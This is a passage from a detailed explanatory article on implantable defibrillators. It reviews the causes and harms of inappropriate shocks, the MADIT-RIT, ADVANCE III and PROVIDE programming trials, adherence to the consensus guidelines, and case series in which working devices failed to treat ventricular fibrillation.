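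Other supraventricular rhythms are the second most common cause, accounting for 36% of the inappropriate shocks in MADIT-II. In ALTITUDE, sinus tachycardia alone accounted for 17% of all first shocks, almost as many as atrial fibrillation. Sinus tachycardia is regular, so the stability rule doesn't help, and the device has to recognize it by its gradual onset and normal beat shape. *Physical Activity Reduction in Patients Following ICD Therapy* (Christof, 2025) found that patients were more active around an inappropriate treatment than around an appropriate one (145 minutes of activity compared with 121), which is consistent with exercise as a trigger. Some other supraventricular rhythms are regular and also start abruptly, so two of the three single-lead discriminators fail to identify them.

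Signals that are not heartbeats at all caused 20% of inappropriate shocks in MADIT-II and about 12% in ALTITUDE. Some of this is noise from a damaged lead or from electrical equipment nearby. Noise can produce intervals far shorter than any real heartbeat, so the device files them in the VF zone, where discriminators usually don't apply. The rest is miscounting: the device takes a T-wave or an atrial signal for an extra beat, or counts one beat twice. Makers have put more work into telling supraventricular rhythms from VT than into recognising interference, according to Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues (2021), in *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!*

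This ranking of causes holds for adults with weak hearts but not for all patients. *Outcomes for patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator at <19 years of age*, a Swedish national study, found inappropriate shocks in 25 of 120 young patients (21%). T-wave oversensing was the leading cause, with 26% of these shocks. Missed medication and harmless arrhythmias each caused 23%, and faulty leads caused only 6%. Devices with electrodes outside the heart have a different pattern of causes and generally shock wrongly more often, as *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports.

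### Pain, injury and a fibrillation that the device caused

Someone whose device has misread atrial fibrillation or a broken wire is usually awake when the shock comes, unlike a patient in VF. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* cites evidence that adults who have had an inappropriate shock feel more pain, and think more about having the device switched off, than those who have had only appropriate ones. Each shock also drains the battery and brings forward the operation to replace the generator.

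Most patients seem to recover physically within days. Christof used the motion data that the devices record to compare patients' activity in the week before and the week after a shock. Activity fell by 4%, or 37 minutes a week, after an appropriate treatment and did not fall measurably after an inappropriate one. Anxiety can last much longer.

A shock can also impair the heart's function. *The Defibrillation Conundrum*, a review of shock-related injury, cites a study of 68 ICD patients who died suddenly. In 29% of them, the shock restored an electrical rhythm but the heart muscle no longer pumped. Such deaths are most common in terminal heart failure, and the review warns that unnecessary treatment may trigger death in these patients. But most of these deaths probably followed a shock for a real arrhythmia, so they are weak evidence of how often an inappropriate shock kills.

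The clearest way an inappropriate shock can kill is by causing the rhythm it is meant to stop. Devices try to avoid this by timing each shock to a heartbeat, but a device that mistakes noise for heartbeats may time the shock to the noise.

Fontoura and colleagues describe a 19-year-old man in Brazil, born with a severe heart defect, who had received a Biotronik ICD in 2013 for primary prevention. The device gave no treatment for five years, then shocked him eight times in one day in June 2018. He lost consciousness for a prolonged period after the third shock.

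The stored recordings showed that the lead had begun to produce bursts of noise, probably because its insulation had failed, and that the device had detected VF 12 times. In four episodes the noise stopped soon enough for the device to cancel the shock. Another burst lasted longer, and the device fired. Later, two inappropriate shocks in a row put the man into real VF. The next three shocks, now appropriate, failed to stop it, but the fourth worked.

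His doctors had switched on discriminators only for the two VT zones, but the noise fell in the VF zone. There the device needed just 10 short intervals out of 14 to detect an arrhythmia, whereas the recommended Biotronik setting is 30 out of 40. A longer count might have kept the device from reacting to more of the bursts, although some of the noise was prolonged. The lead's electrical resistance had changed but was still within the normal range when doctors checked it. They switched off the shocks, moved him to intensive care and implanted a new lead, after which he had no further shocks. Because they left the old lead in place, nobody could confirm the insulation fault.

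Fontoura and colleagues cite two earlier reports of inappropriate treatment causing VF, with life-threatening or fatal results, but case reports cannot show how common this is. For a rough check, in SCD-HeFT, two of the 87 patients who had received only inappropriate shocks later died suddenly of an arrhythmia (2.3%), as did 13 of the 542 who had received no shock (2.4%). If inappropriate shocks often caused fatal VF, the rate in the first group should be higher. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers could read the device after death in only 64 of 173 cases.

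### Whether shocks shorten life

Many doctors came to believe that, beyond these rare accidents, every shock damages the heart a little and so raises the risk of dying later. This belief comes mainly from an analysis by Poole and colleagues. They counted each patient as unshocked until the first shock and as shocked from then on, and adjusted for age, heart function and other differences at the start of the trial. They reported the results as hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that patients in one group die at twice the rate of the other.

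The ratio was 5.68 (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 8.12) for an appropriate shock and 1.98 (1.29 to 3.05) for an inappropriate one. These ratios partly reflect people who were already dying when the device fired. When the researchers ignored shocks in the last 24 hours of life, the ratios fell to 2.99 and 1.57, and the second was no longer clearly different from 1. In MADIT-II, the ratio for inappropriate shocks was similar, at 2.29.

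The Heart Rhythm Society objected at once. DAIC's *Study Finds Defibrillator Shocks May Increase Mortality, HRS Disputes Claim* (2008) quotes the society's president replying that SCD-HeFT had shown that ICDs save lives. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the shocks increase mortality, since a device can save many lives and still cause a few deaths through its shocks.

The better objection is that a shock may be a sign of a failing heart rather than a cause of it. Adjusting for a patient's condition at the start of a trial doesn't remove this problem, because hearts get worse afterwards, and a worsening heart is more likely to go into VT or atrial fibrillation. *Shocks burden and increased mortality in implantable cardioverter-defibrillator patients* has the same weakness. It found a ratio of 1.55 for shocks of any type after adjusting for a heart-failure risk score, but that score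 was measured at the time of the implant.

The two explanations make different predictions about shocks for noise. A broken wire has little to do with how sick the heart is, but the shock is just as strong. If shocks themselves shorten life, patients shocked for noise should die sooner too. Powell and colleagues could test this because they had sorted first shocks by the rhythm that triggered them and matched the patients to 3,630 others who had received no shock.

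| Trigger of the first shock | Hazard ratio for death, compared with no shock |
|---|---|
| VF or irregular VT | 2.10 |
| Regular VT | 1.65 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 1.61 |
| Sinus or other supraventricular tachycardia | 0.97 |
| Noise or oversensing | 0.91 |

I think of the last two rows as the important ones.

The data show no excess deaths after shocks triggered by neither a dangerous rhythm nor atrial fibrillation. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 for the supraventricular group and 0.5 to 1.7 for noise, which is evidence against a doubling of risk but doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The study included only people who survived their first shock, so it doesn't count anyone killed by that shock. MDedge's *ALTITUDE Study* reports that Boston Scientific sponsored the project and that Powell was a consultant to the company, which had an interest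 in finding shocks harmless.

A later paper, *Survival After Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (Aktaş, Younis and colleagues, 2021), pooled five trials with 5,516 patients, including MADIT-II. It found a risk ratio for death of 1.23 in patients who had received only inappropriate shocks, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.42). The risk of death followed the severity of the arrhythmia. It was more than twice as high in patients treated for VF or for VT of at least 200 bpm, but not clearly higher in those treated for slower VT.

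With one exception, the evidence on the number of shocks supports the same conclusion. In SCD-HeFT, further inappropriate shocks after the first added no measurable risk, which would be surprising if each one did damage. By contrast, *A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* cites a ratio of 3.7 for patients with five or more. A study by Kleemann and colleagues, summarised in *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, may explain the difference. It found that the outlook was worse after multiple shocks for atrial fibrillation, but not after shocks from lead failure.

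The most serious evidence for direct harm comes from MADIT-RIT, the trial of higher rate thresholds and longer waits. In *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) found a ratio of 2.61 for inappropriate treatment, and that patients with conventional settings died at twice the rate of those with a high rate threshold. The trial assigned settings at random, so sicker hearts are an unlikely explanation for the second result. But only 71 of the 1,500 patients died, and the settings changed how often the device paced the heart as well as how often it shocked. The trial is therefore good evidence that needless treatment can harm, but much weaker evidence that the shock causes the harm.

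On balance, the rhythm behind the shock explains most of the extra deaths. Consistent with this, atrial fibrillation is itself associated with a higher risk of death in heart failure. MDedge reports that a shock for atrial fibrillation may also be a sign that the patient is taking too little of a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and improves survival. Or the shock may restore a normal rhythm in someone who is not taking a blood thinner, and so raise the risk of a stroke. In that case the shock itself would cause the harm, through a clot rather than damage to the heart muscle.

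## The MADIT-RIT trial of higher thresholds and longer waits

Until about 2012, doctors usually set ICDs to treat a fast rhythm within a few seconds and at fairly low heart rates, which they thought was necessary to prevent sudden death. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they accepted more inappropriate shocks because they feared a patient left in VT or VF would deteriorate.

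This made sense for the first patients, who had survived several cardiac arrests and in whom any fast rhythm was quite likely to be dangerous. The settings hardly changed when doctors began to implant the device in primary-prevention patients, even though early treatment made less sense for them because most never have a deadly rhythm. Antitachycardia pacing also made early treatment seem to do little harm, because a needless burst of pacing doesn't hurt.

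There was little evidence for any particular settings. Morgan, Sterns and colleagues (2004), in *A trial design for evaluation of empiric programming of implantable cardioverter defibrillators*, noted that an ICD had more than 100 settings and that nobody had studied whether tailoring them to each patient helped. PREPARE, an early test of more lenient settings, gave 700 patients a VT detection rate of 182 bpm and a longer wait. In the first year, 9% of them received a shock, compared with 17% of patients with conventional settings, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*. But the comparison patients came from earlier trials, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the two groups of patients.

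### Three groups with different settings

MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, was the first large randomised trial of higher thresholds and longer waits. Arthur Moss, who had defended Mirowski's project 40 years earlier, led the trial. Boston Scientific, which made the devices, paid for it. The investigators assigned 1,500 primary-prevention patients to one of three groups and followed them for 1.4 years on average. Every patient had a lead in the atrium as well as the ventricle, so the trial did not cover single-lead devices. Varma, Jones and colleagues (2019) set out the delays in the conventional and delayed groups in *How Well Do Results From Randomized Clinical Trials and/or Recommendations*.

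| | Conventional | High rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Rhythm of 170–199 bpm | treat after 2.5 s | record only | treat after 60 s |
| Rhythm of 200–249 bpm | treat after 1 s | treat after 2.5 s | treat after 12 s |
| Rhythm of 250 bpm or more | treat after 1 s | treat after 2.5 s | treat after 2.5 s |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients with appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
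| Deaths from any cause | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

The delays start only after the device has found 8 fast intervals out of 10. With conventional settings, a device could start treating a rhythm of 180 bpm about five seconds after it began. With delayed settings, it would wait more than a minute before treating the same rhythm, and with high-rate settings it would never treat the rhythm unless the rhythm sped up. The delayed group also used a discriminator that compares the shape of the beats, so its results do not come from the delay alone.

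The trial's main question was whether the new settings would reduce inappropriate therapy, which here includes pacing as well as shocks. Inappropriate therapy fell by more than three quarters in both groups with the new settings.

The fall in appropriate therapy is more surprising. The investigators assigned patients at random, so real VT should have been about equally common in all three groups. Yet 22% of the conventional group received treatment for it, compared with 6% of the delayed group. Nearly three quarters of the patients treated "appropriately" under the conventional settings seem to have had episodes that would have ended by themselves within the delay. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) draws the same conclusion about slower VTs. In the high-rate group, some untreated VTs may have lasted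 longer without doing noticeable harm.

Stored signals cannot reveal these unnecessary treatments, so it took a comparison between groups to show how many there were.

The main worry about waiting longer was that more patients would faint, but the trial found no clear increase. Compared with conventional settings, the hazard ratio for fainting was 1.32 in the high-rate group and 1.09 in the delayed group, and chance could easily explain either result.

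### Mostly pacing, not shocks

Most of the therapy that the new settings avoided was pacing. About four in five of the conventional patients who had inappropriate therapy had pacing as their first inappropriate treatment. The first inappropriate treatment was a shock in about 4% of the conventional group, 2% of the high-rate group and 3% of the delayed group. Loughlin, Datino and colleagues (2021) note in *Predictors of adoption and impact of evidence-based programming* that appropriate shocks were about as common with the new settings as with the old ones. The drop in appropriate therapy was therefore almost entirely a drop in pacing.

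A patient would therefore have noticed a much smaller improvement than the headline figure suggests. The settings spared about one patient in six a needless burst of pacing, which many people do not feel, and about one in 50 a first needless shock.

### Why fewer patients died

Patients in the high-rate group died at about half the rate of those in the conventional group (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). The result for the delayed group was similar but slightly less certain (0.56, 0.30 to 1.02).

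The investigators suggested that fewer inappropriate shocks meant less damage to the heart, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*. This is hard to believe as the main explanation. The conventional group had 18 more deaths than the high-rate group, but only about ten more patients whose first inappropriate treatment was a shock. The real gap was wider, because some patients who were paced first will have been shocked later. Even so, a very large share of the extra shocks would have had to be fatal to explain most of the extra deaths, and people shocked because of noise or a fast sinus rhythm do not seem to die sooner than people who get no shock.

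Needless pacing is the other candidate. A burst of pacing can speed up a VT or turn it into VF, and the American College of Cardiology's summary raised the question of whether every patient needs pacing switched on. However, Ruwald and colleagues found no extra deaths among patients whose only treatment was appropriate pacing. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 2.88, so the data are compatible with both no harm and a near tripling of the risk.

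The same analysis suggests that neither kind of treatment explains the whole difference. Conventional settings were still associated with twice the death rate of high-rate settings after adjusting for the treatments patients had received. If the treatments had caused the extra deaths, this adjustment should have removed most of the gap.

Chance is therefore likely part of the explanation for the lower mortality. Only 40 of the 71 deaths in the trial had a known cardiac cause. With so few deaths, the true effect of the change in settings is probably smaller than the halving of mortality seen in the trial.

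### ADVANCE III and PROVIDE

Two other large randomised trials tested similar settings in other companies' devices. *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues, 2013) reported ADVANCE III, which enrolled 1,902 patients with Medtronic devices. A quarter of them had an ICD for secondary prevention. In one group, the device treated the patient only after 30 out of 40 intervals between heartbeats were short. In the other, the threshold was 18 out of 24.

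At the rates involved, 12 extra intervals take less than four seconds. This short delay cut treatments from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years, and first inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1, so many of the episodes that trigger a device are evidently very short.

The PROVIDE trial compared conventional settings with a combination of higher rate thresholds, longer waits, pacing and better-tuned discriminators in 1,670 primary-prevention patients. *Programming implantable cardioverter-defibrillators in patients with primary prevention indication* (Saeed, Hanna and colleagues, 2014) reports that 12.4% of patients with the new settings received a shock within two years, compared with 19.4% of those with conventional settings. Because the trial tested the four changes together, it can't show which of them reduced shocks.

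The table gives the results for death and fainting. A ratio below 1 favours the new settings.

| Comparison with conventional settings | Death (95% interval) | Fainting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MADIT-RIT, high rate | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 1.32 (0.71–2.47) |
| MADIT-RIT, delayed | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) | 1.09 (0.58–2.05) |
| ADVANCE III | 0.87 (p = 0.50) | 1.60 (0.76–3.41) |
| PROVIDE | 0.70 (0.50–0.98) | 1.64 (0.69–3.90) |

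Needless treatment fell in all three trials, but the results for deaths were less consistent. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that ADVANCE III found no clear difference in deaths because its delay was shorter. The American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) reports that the longer wait seemed to reduce mortality among the trial's 545 patients with single-lead devices, but a favourable subgroup result is weak evidence when the trial has no clear overall effect. A rough average of the three trials, weighted by precision and using the high-rate group for MADIT-RIT, gives a ratio of about 0.7 for deaths. The new settings therefore probably lower mortality, but by less than MADIT-RIT alone suggests.

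Longer waits probably cause a few more faints. Every estimate for fainting in the table is above 1, and the same rough average gives a ratio of about 1.5, with an interval from just under 1 to about 2.2. However, the trials did not all define fainting in the same way, and chance could explain any increase found in a single trial. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* also cites meta-analyses that found no increase.

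In ADVANCE III, there were 1.2 more faints per 100 patient-years, but 6.5 fewer first inappropriate shocks. Most patients would probably accept that trade, but someone who works on scaffolding might not.

### How unequal costs set a threshold

Early settings rested on the idea that a missed shock is far worse than a needless one. A simple formula shows what follows from this. Let p be the probability that the current rhythm will kill the patient unless the device shocks. Let C_wrong be the harm from giving an unneeded shock, and C_missed the harm from failing to give a needed one.

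Shocking is a mistake only if the rhythm is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Withholding the shock is a mistake only if the rhythm is deadly, so its expected cost is p × C_missed. The device should shock when

(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. If a missed shock were 999 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold would be 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%. The device should then shock even if 998 out of 1,000 such rhythms are harmless.

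The figure of 999 is only an example of how many needless shocks a person might accept to avoid one missed shock. Some patients would surely accept fewer, but any large ratio gives a low threshold, which looks like a strong argument for the early settings.

The argument fails because it compares shocking now with never shocking. An ICD can also wait a few seconds and shock if the rhythm continues. Waiting adds only a small chance of a missed shock.

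Suppose that a device detects 1,000 fast rhythms. A hundred of them are deadly and 900 are harmless, and 700 of the harmless ones stop within five seconds. Suppose also that a five-second delay costs the patient 0.5% of the chance of being saved, which is what the Dutch figures for people without ICDs imply if the slope applies from the first second. With a needless shock counted as 1 and a missed one as 999, the costs are:

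| Policy | Needless shocks | Missed shocks, or the equivalent in lost chances | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shock | 0 | 100 | 99,900 |
| Shock at once | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Wait 5 seconds, shock if the rhythm continues | 200 | 0.5 | about 700 |

Each of these rhythms has a 10% chance of being deadly, which is 100 times the threshold in the formula, so shocking at once is much better than never shocking. Waiting is better than either, because it avoids 700 needless shocks and misses, on average, half a necessary one.

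In general, waiting is the better choice when

s × (1 − p) × C_wrong > p × d × C_missed

where s is the share of harmless episodes that stop during the wait, and d is the chance that the wait makes a treatable rhythm fatal. In the early argument, doctors in effect used the full value of C_missed, but for a short wait d may reduce it by a factor of several hundred.

Shocking at once would be the better policy if more than about 13% of the episodes were deadly. But the Dutch slope comes from people who waited many minutes for a shock, and the first few seconds may matter much less. If a five-second delay reduced the chance of rescue by only 0.1%, the total harm from waiting would be about 300, and waiting would remain the better policy until about 44% of the episodes were deadly.

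Some evidence supports the idea that so many episodes stop this quickly. *Extended detection time to reduce shocks is safe* reports on 705 secondary-prevention patients whose devices needed either 18 out of 24 intervals or 30 out of 40 to detect VF. The longer wait cut treated VF episodes from 1.48 to 0.44 per patient per year, a fall of 70%. However, the time to a patient's first VF treatment did not differ between the groups, so the fall may have come largely from a few patients with many episodes. After a year, 96.9% of the patients with the longer wait and 97.7% of the others had not fainted from an arrhythmia, which met the study's test for the longer wait being no worse.

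A higher rate threshold also leaves a later shock possible, but less reliably. The high-rate settings will treat a VT of 180 bpm if it speeds up to 210, but never if it stays at 180, even if it slowly exhausts a weak heart. Some deaths have followed from such settings.

The formula also helps to explain why early settings paced so readily. If needless pacing does almost no harm, the threshold for pacing is close to zero, and the device should pace even when there is only a slight chance that the patient needs it. MADIT-RIT made the assumption that needless pacing is harmless much harder to defend, though it did not prove that needless pacing kills.

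### From the trials to official advice

In an editorial accompanying MADIT-RIT, Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, urged doctors to favour waiting over quick detection, Cardiovascular Business reports. He then helped write the *2015 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/SOLAECE Expert Consensus Statement*, which the Heart Rhythm Society and three other heart-rhythm societies published in November 2015. Its 32 recommendations cover detection and treatment, pacing for slow heartbeats, and the testing of new implants.

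For primary prevention, the recommended wait of 6 to 12 seconds is a compromise between the trials. It is close to the setting in ADVANCE III and far shorter than the 60-second wait at slower rates in MADIT-RIT's delayed group.

The 2019 update by Stiles and colleagues revised the recommended settings for each manufacturer's devices after reports of patients harmed under the earlier ones. The panel stated that its settings differed from the factory settings, did not exactly match those tested in the trials, and were not necessarily ones the manufacturers would recommend. A doctor who follows the advice therefore often has to change the factory settings.

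### How many devices follow the advice

Estimates of how widely doctors followed MADIT-RIT depend heavily on how strictly researchers define following it. Varma and colleagues examined 232,982 US patients with Boston Scientific devices. Fewer than 1% had settings that matched either of the trial's new groups before MADIT-RIT, compared with 13.6% of devices implanted afterwards. Doctors chose the high-rate settings more than three times as often as the delayed ones, perhaps because they are simpler to program.

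Before the trial, about 40% of devices already met a looser standard, which required either waiting at least six seconds or treating only rhythms of 185 bpm or more. That share rose to 57% in 2013, the year after publication, and to 71% in 2015. In the year after the societies issued their advice, it rose only to 73%. Doctors seem to have responded to the trial but very little to the official recommendations based on it, perhaps partly because those willing to change had already done so.

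Stricter standards produce much lower adherence figures in recent patients too. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues checked 1,815 European primary-prevention devices from several makers, implanted between 2018 and 2022. They found that 68.7% did not meet the recommended standard, and about a third could treat rhythms of 180 bpm or slower. Cardiac Rhythm News reported in *One in three patients treated in line with ICD guidelines* that one in three patients who received ICDs at three centres between 2014 and 2016 had settings that matched the advice. Those patients received about half as many shocks as the rest.

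Some doctors may have good reasons to depart from the advice, such as a patient's known slow VT, and the databases rarely record them. But these reasons seem unlikely to apply to two thirds of primary-prevention patients.

### Who sets the threshold in practice

Doctors are responsible for setting the threshold, but they often keep the factory settings, so in practice the manufacturer sets much of it. *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) describes Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where doctors mostly followed the makers' defaults until the hospital adopted the consensus settings as its standard in November 2021. Under the old practice, the devices typically treated VT from 150 to 170 bpm. In a comparison of 126 matched patients, a third of those with other settings received pacing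 or a shock, compared with a ninth of those with consensus settings. Most patients with consensus settings were treated more recently, so better drugs may explain some of the difference.

The clearest evidence comes from June 2020, when Boston Scientific changed its factory settings to make high-rate programming easier. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*, compared Italian patients before and after the change. The share of devices that recorded rhythms in the slowest zone without treating them rose from 18% before 2020 to 88% in 2023, a much larger change than trial results and official advice had produced in more than seven years.

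But doctors don't always keep the factory settings. Only 15% of the Italian devices met every high-rate criterion in 2023, up from 0.3%, so most doctors still changed something or kept an older habit. The pattern was similar for Medtronic's devices. Bennett, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming practices and its impact on therapies*, found that the share of devices requiring at least 30 intervals out of 40 rose from 17% before May 2013 to 67% after February 2016. The share that treated only rhythms of 188 bpm or more rose much less, from 41% to 49%. Loughlin and colleagues found that Spanish doctors often switched on treatment for slower rhythms in primary-prevention patients. When doctors depart from the recommended settings, they often seem to choose more treatment, as one would expect if they worry more about a missed VT than a needless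 shock.

The Spanish study also shows a less visible influence on doctors, that of the manufacturer's technicians. Medtronic's technicians attend every implant of the company's devices in Spain and advise the doctor on settings. In late 2014 and early 2015, they all had to attend lectures on ADVANCE III and were told to recommend the trial's settings. Doctors used those settings in 32% of implants between the trial's publication and the end of the lectures, in 63% over the next several months, and in 45% after the societies published their advice. Loughlin and colleagues concluded that the lectures had little effect, because use of the settings grew more slowly after them than before, but the last two periods were too short to settle the question.

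They also found that doctors were more likely to use the trial's settings if the device came with a count of 30 out of 40 already programmed. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives an odds ratio of 4.4 in its text and 2.5 in its table, though both are large. According to MDedge's *Long detection cuts inappropriate shocks*, the ADVANCE III investigators had suggested that some makers' factory settings might be too conservative.

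The settings chosen at implant usually stay in place, so a new default reaches future patients quickly but very few existing ones. Among US patients who already had a Boston Scientific device when MADIT-RIT appeared, 36% had no reprogramming afterwards. Doctors reprogrammed the other 58,739 in person at least once, but gave only 2% of them the trial's settings. In Italy, the share of devices that met every high-rate criterion was 4% at the first check and 5% at the last.

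Varma and colleagues cite a project that sent each centre a report on its own defibrillator settings and trained its staff. Use of the recommended settings improved by 20%, including among patients who already had their devices, and patients with those settings had a 25% lower risk of a shock.

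## Deaths in which a working defibrillator did not shock

Higher rate thresholds and longer waits make an ICD harder to trigger, which reduces needless treatment but can also leave VF untreated. A device with no fault can miss VF. *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light* describes two operating-table tests of the Boston Scientific generator that could not sense VF. In the first, the generator missed the VF completely and tried to pace the heart. In the second, it cancelled one shock, and the next one failed. Doctors had to rescue the patient with an external defibrillator both times. The company examined the returned generator and found it "operating normally as programmed and designed."

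*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients whose working defibrillators failed to treat a deadly rhythm in time. None was acutely ill, and their doctors expected them to live for more than a year. Five died, four survived because someone used an external defibrillator, and one received a late shock from the implant. In nine patients, the ventricular fibrillation did not meet the detection rules that doctors had programmed, even though eight of the ten devices had rate limits within the range that the heart-rhythm societies recommended in 2015.

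### One cancelled shock

One of the five who died was a 66-year-old man with a primary-prevention device from St. Jude Medical, now part of Abbott. The device had saved him once by ending VF with a single shock, and his doctor did not change the settings. The device treated rhythms of 190 bpm or more after 24 fast intervals, and rhythms of 250 bpm or more after 12. Two months later he collapsed in front of a witness. The times below count from the start of the device's recording.

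| Time | Heart rhythm | What the device did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | VT at about 153 bpm | Nothing, because the rate was below 190 bpm |
| 6 s | VT becomes irregular, then turns into VF | Began to count fast intervals |
| 13.4 s | VF | Detected VF, gave a burst of pacing and started to charge |
| 21.2 s | VF | Missed three small signals in a row and so measured a gap of 852 ms |
| 21.8 s | VF | Finished charging |
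| 22.4 s | VF | Declared the rhythm normal and cancelled the shock |

The device missed small signals that followed a large one because its sensing threshold had not yet dropped low enough to detect them. Earlier in the episode, it had missed six signals in a row. Features that stop the device from counting T-waves may have made the problem worse.

Each run of missed signals looks to the device like one slow heartbeat. This model ended an episode after five intervals in a row that were slower than the lowest rate it treated. It skipped any interval that fell in a different rate zone from the average of that interval and the three before it. The device sensed the fifth slow interval correctly at 332 ms (181 bpm), but counted it as slow because the limit was 315 ms (190 bpm).

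PROVIDE, the trial of this company's devices, had used a limit of 180 bpm, or 333 ms. With that setting, the 332 ms interval would have been fast by one millisecond. The 852 ms gap would still have made the average slow, so the device would have skipped the interval and the episode would have continued. The capacitors were already full, and according to Thøgersen and colleagues, the device would have fired on the next fast beat, which came 254 ms later.

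Instead it restarted its count from zero. It now needed 24 intervals shorter than 315 ms or 12 shorter than 240 ms, and with so many signals missing, it reached neither count. Paramedics stopped the VF 13 minutes after the collapse, but the man died of brain damage.

A shorter count might have given the device a second chance, and better sensing would have avoided the problem. The high rate limit mattered because it left almost no room for missed beats. The limit of 190 bpm was within the range that the 2015 advice allowed, but slightly above the preferred values of 185 to 188 bpm, which varied by manufacturer. A preferred value would not have produced a prompt shock either, because the 332 ms interval would still have counted as slow.

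The rule that an ICD must deliver the next shock after a cancelled one did not help here, because the device never detected VF again. The rule also does not protect against every run of cancellations. A 76-year-old man in the same series, also with a St. Jude device, had three shocks cancelled during one long episode before a later shock saved him. The device had apparently classified the episode as over each time and treated the VF that followed as a new episode.

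### Other routes to a missed shock

Some devices failed before VF began, leaving a VT untreated until it deteriorated. A 62-year-old man's Medtronic device treated only rhythms of 200 bpm or more, and only after 30 of 40 intervals were that fast. His VT stayed between roughly 180 and 207 bpm for much of 46 minutes, then turned into VF, which the device also missed, and he died. The device would have treated the VT if its limit had been 182 bpm, a setting that trials had tested in Medtronic devices.

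VF that follows a long VT may also be harder to detect. Changes in the starved heart muscle can slow the electrical signals or stop some of them from reaching the lead, so the device measures a lower rate. Thøgersen and colleagues could identify the starting rhythm in eight patients, and in seven it was an untreated VT. This weakens the assumption that a device can safely ignore a slower VT because it will detect any VF that develops.

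Discriminators caused the death of a 75-year-old man with a Biotronik device. The device measured a 19% jump in heart rate when his VT started, but its onset rule required 20%, so it classified the rhythm as supraventricular and withheld treatment. Thirteen minutes later he was in VF. The device missed some signals and measured a lower rate, 217 bpm, which put the VF in a zone where the stability rule applied. Because VF is irregular, the device withheld treatment under that rule too.

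Lowering the rate limit would not have prevented every failure. An 87-year-old man's Medtronic device had a VT limit of only 150 bpm, but its VT counter reset to zero after a single slow interval, and undersensing kept producing slow intervals. In another Medtronic device, software that checks for broken leads to prevent inappropriate shocks misclassified double-counted signals as a lead fault. It then raised the number of fast intervals needed to detect VF from 18 of 24 to 30 of 40 while the 41-year-old patient was in cardiac arrest. He was still in hospital after the implant operation, and staff saved him with external shocks.

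A second series suggests which of these routes are common. *Failure to detect life-threatening arrhythmias in ICDs using single-chamber detection criteria* (Stroobandt, Duytschaever and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 missed episodes in 24 patients, 12 of whom died.

| What went wrong | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The device wrongly declared the episode over | 15 |
| It took VF or irregular VT for a supraventricular rhythm | 9 |
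| It took regular VT for a supraventricular rhythm | 9 |
| It wrongly cancelled a shock | 8 |
| The rate was below the limit | 6 |
| It took one long episode for several short ones | 3 |

In 23 of the 50 episodes, the device had begun to respond but then lost track of the rhythm or failed to deliver the shock. In only six was the rhythm too slow to trigger treatment. In all nine cases where the device mistook VF or irregular VT for a supraventricular rhythm, doctors had left the stability rule on at rates between 222 and 250 bpm. That setting is easy to change, and Thøgersen and colleagues say stability rules have little value above 200 bpm.

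### Settings borrowed from another company's trial

The 2015 panel recommended the same range of 185 to 200 bpm for every make of device, but each trial had used only one company's devices. The slowest treated rate was 180 bpm in St. Jude's trial, 182 to 188 bpm in Medtronic's studies, and 200 bpm in the high-rate group of MADIT-RIT. MADIT-RIT used Boston Scientific devices, which took less than about five seconds to detect a rhythm.

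A limit of 200 bpm is stricter in some devices than in others. Boston Scientific's VF counter allows up to 40% of intervals to be slow, compared with 33% for Biotronik's and 25% for Medtronic's. The 62-year-old man's settings combined Boston Scientific's rate limit with Medtronic's stricter and longer count, and no trial had tested the two together. At least four of the ten patients would have received a prompt shock with a rate limit tested in their own make of device.

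Only one of the ten patients had trial-tested settings for his own device, and he got a timely first shock. His Boston Scientific device treated the first episodes of VF correctly, but the signal shrank after each shock. After the sixth shock, the device could no longer sense the VF, and he needed an external defibrillator.

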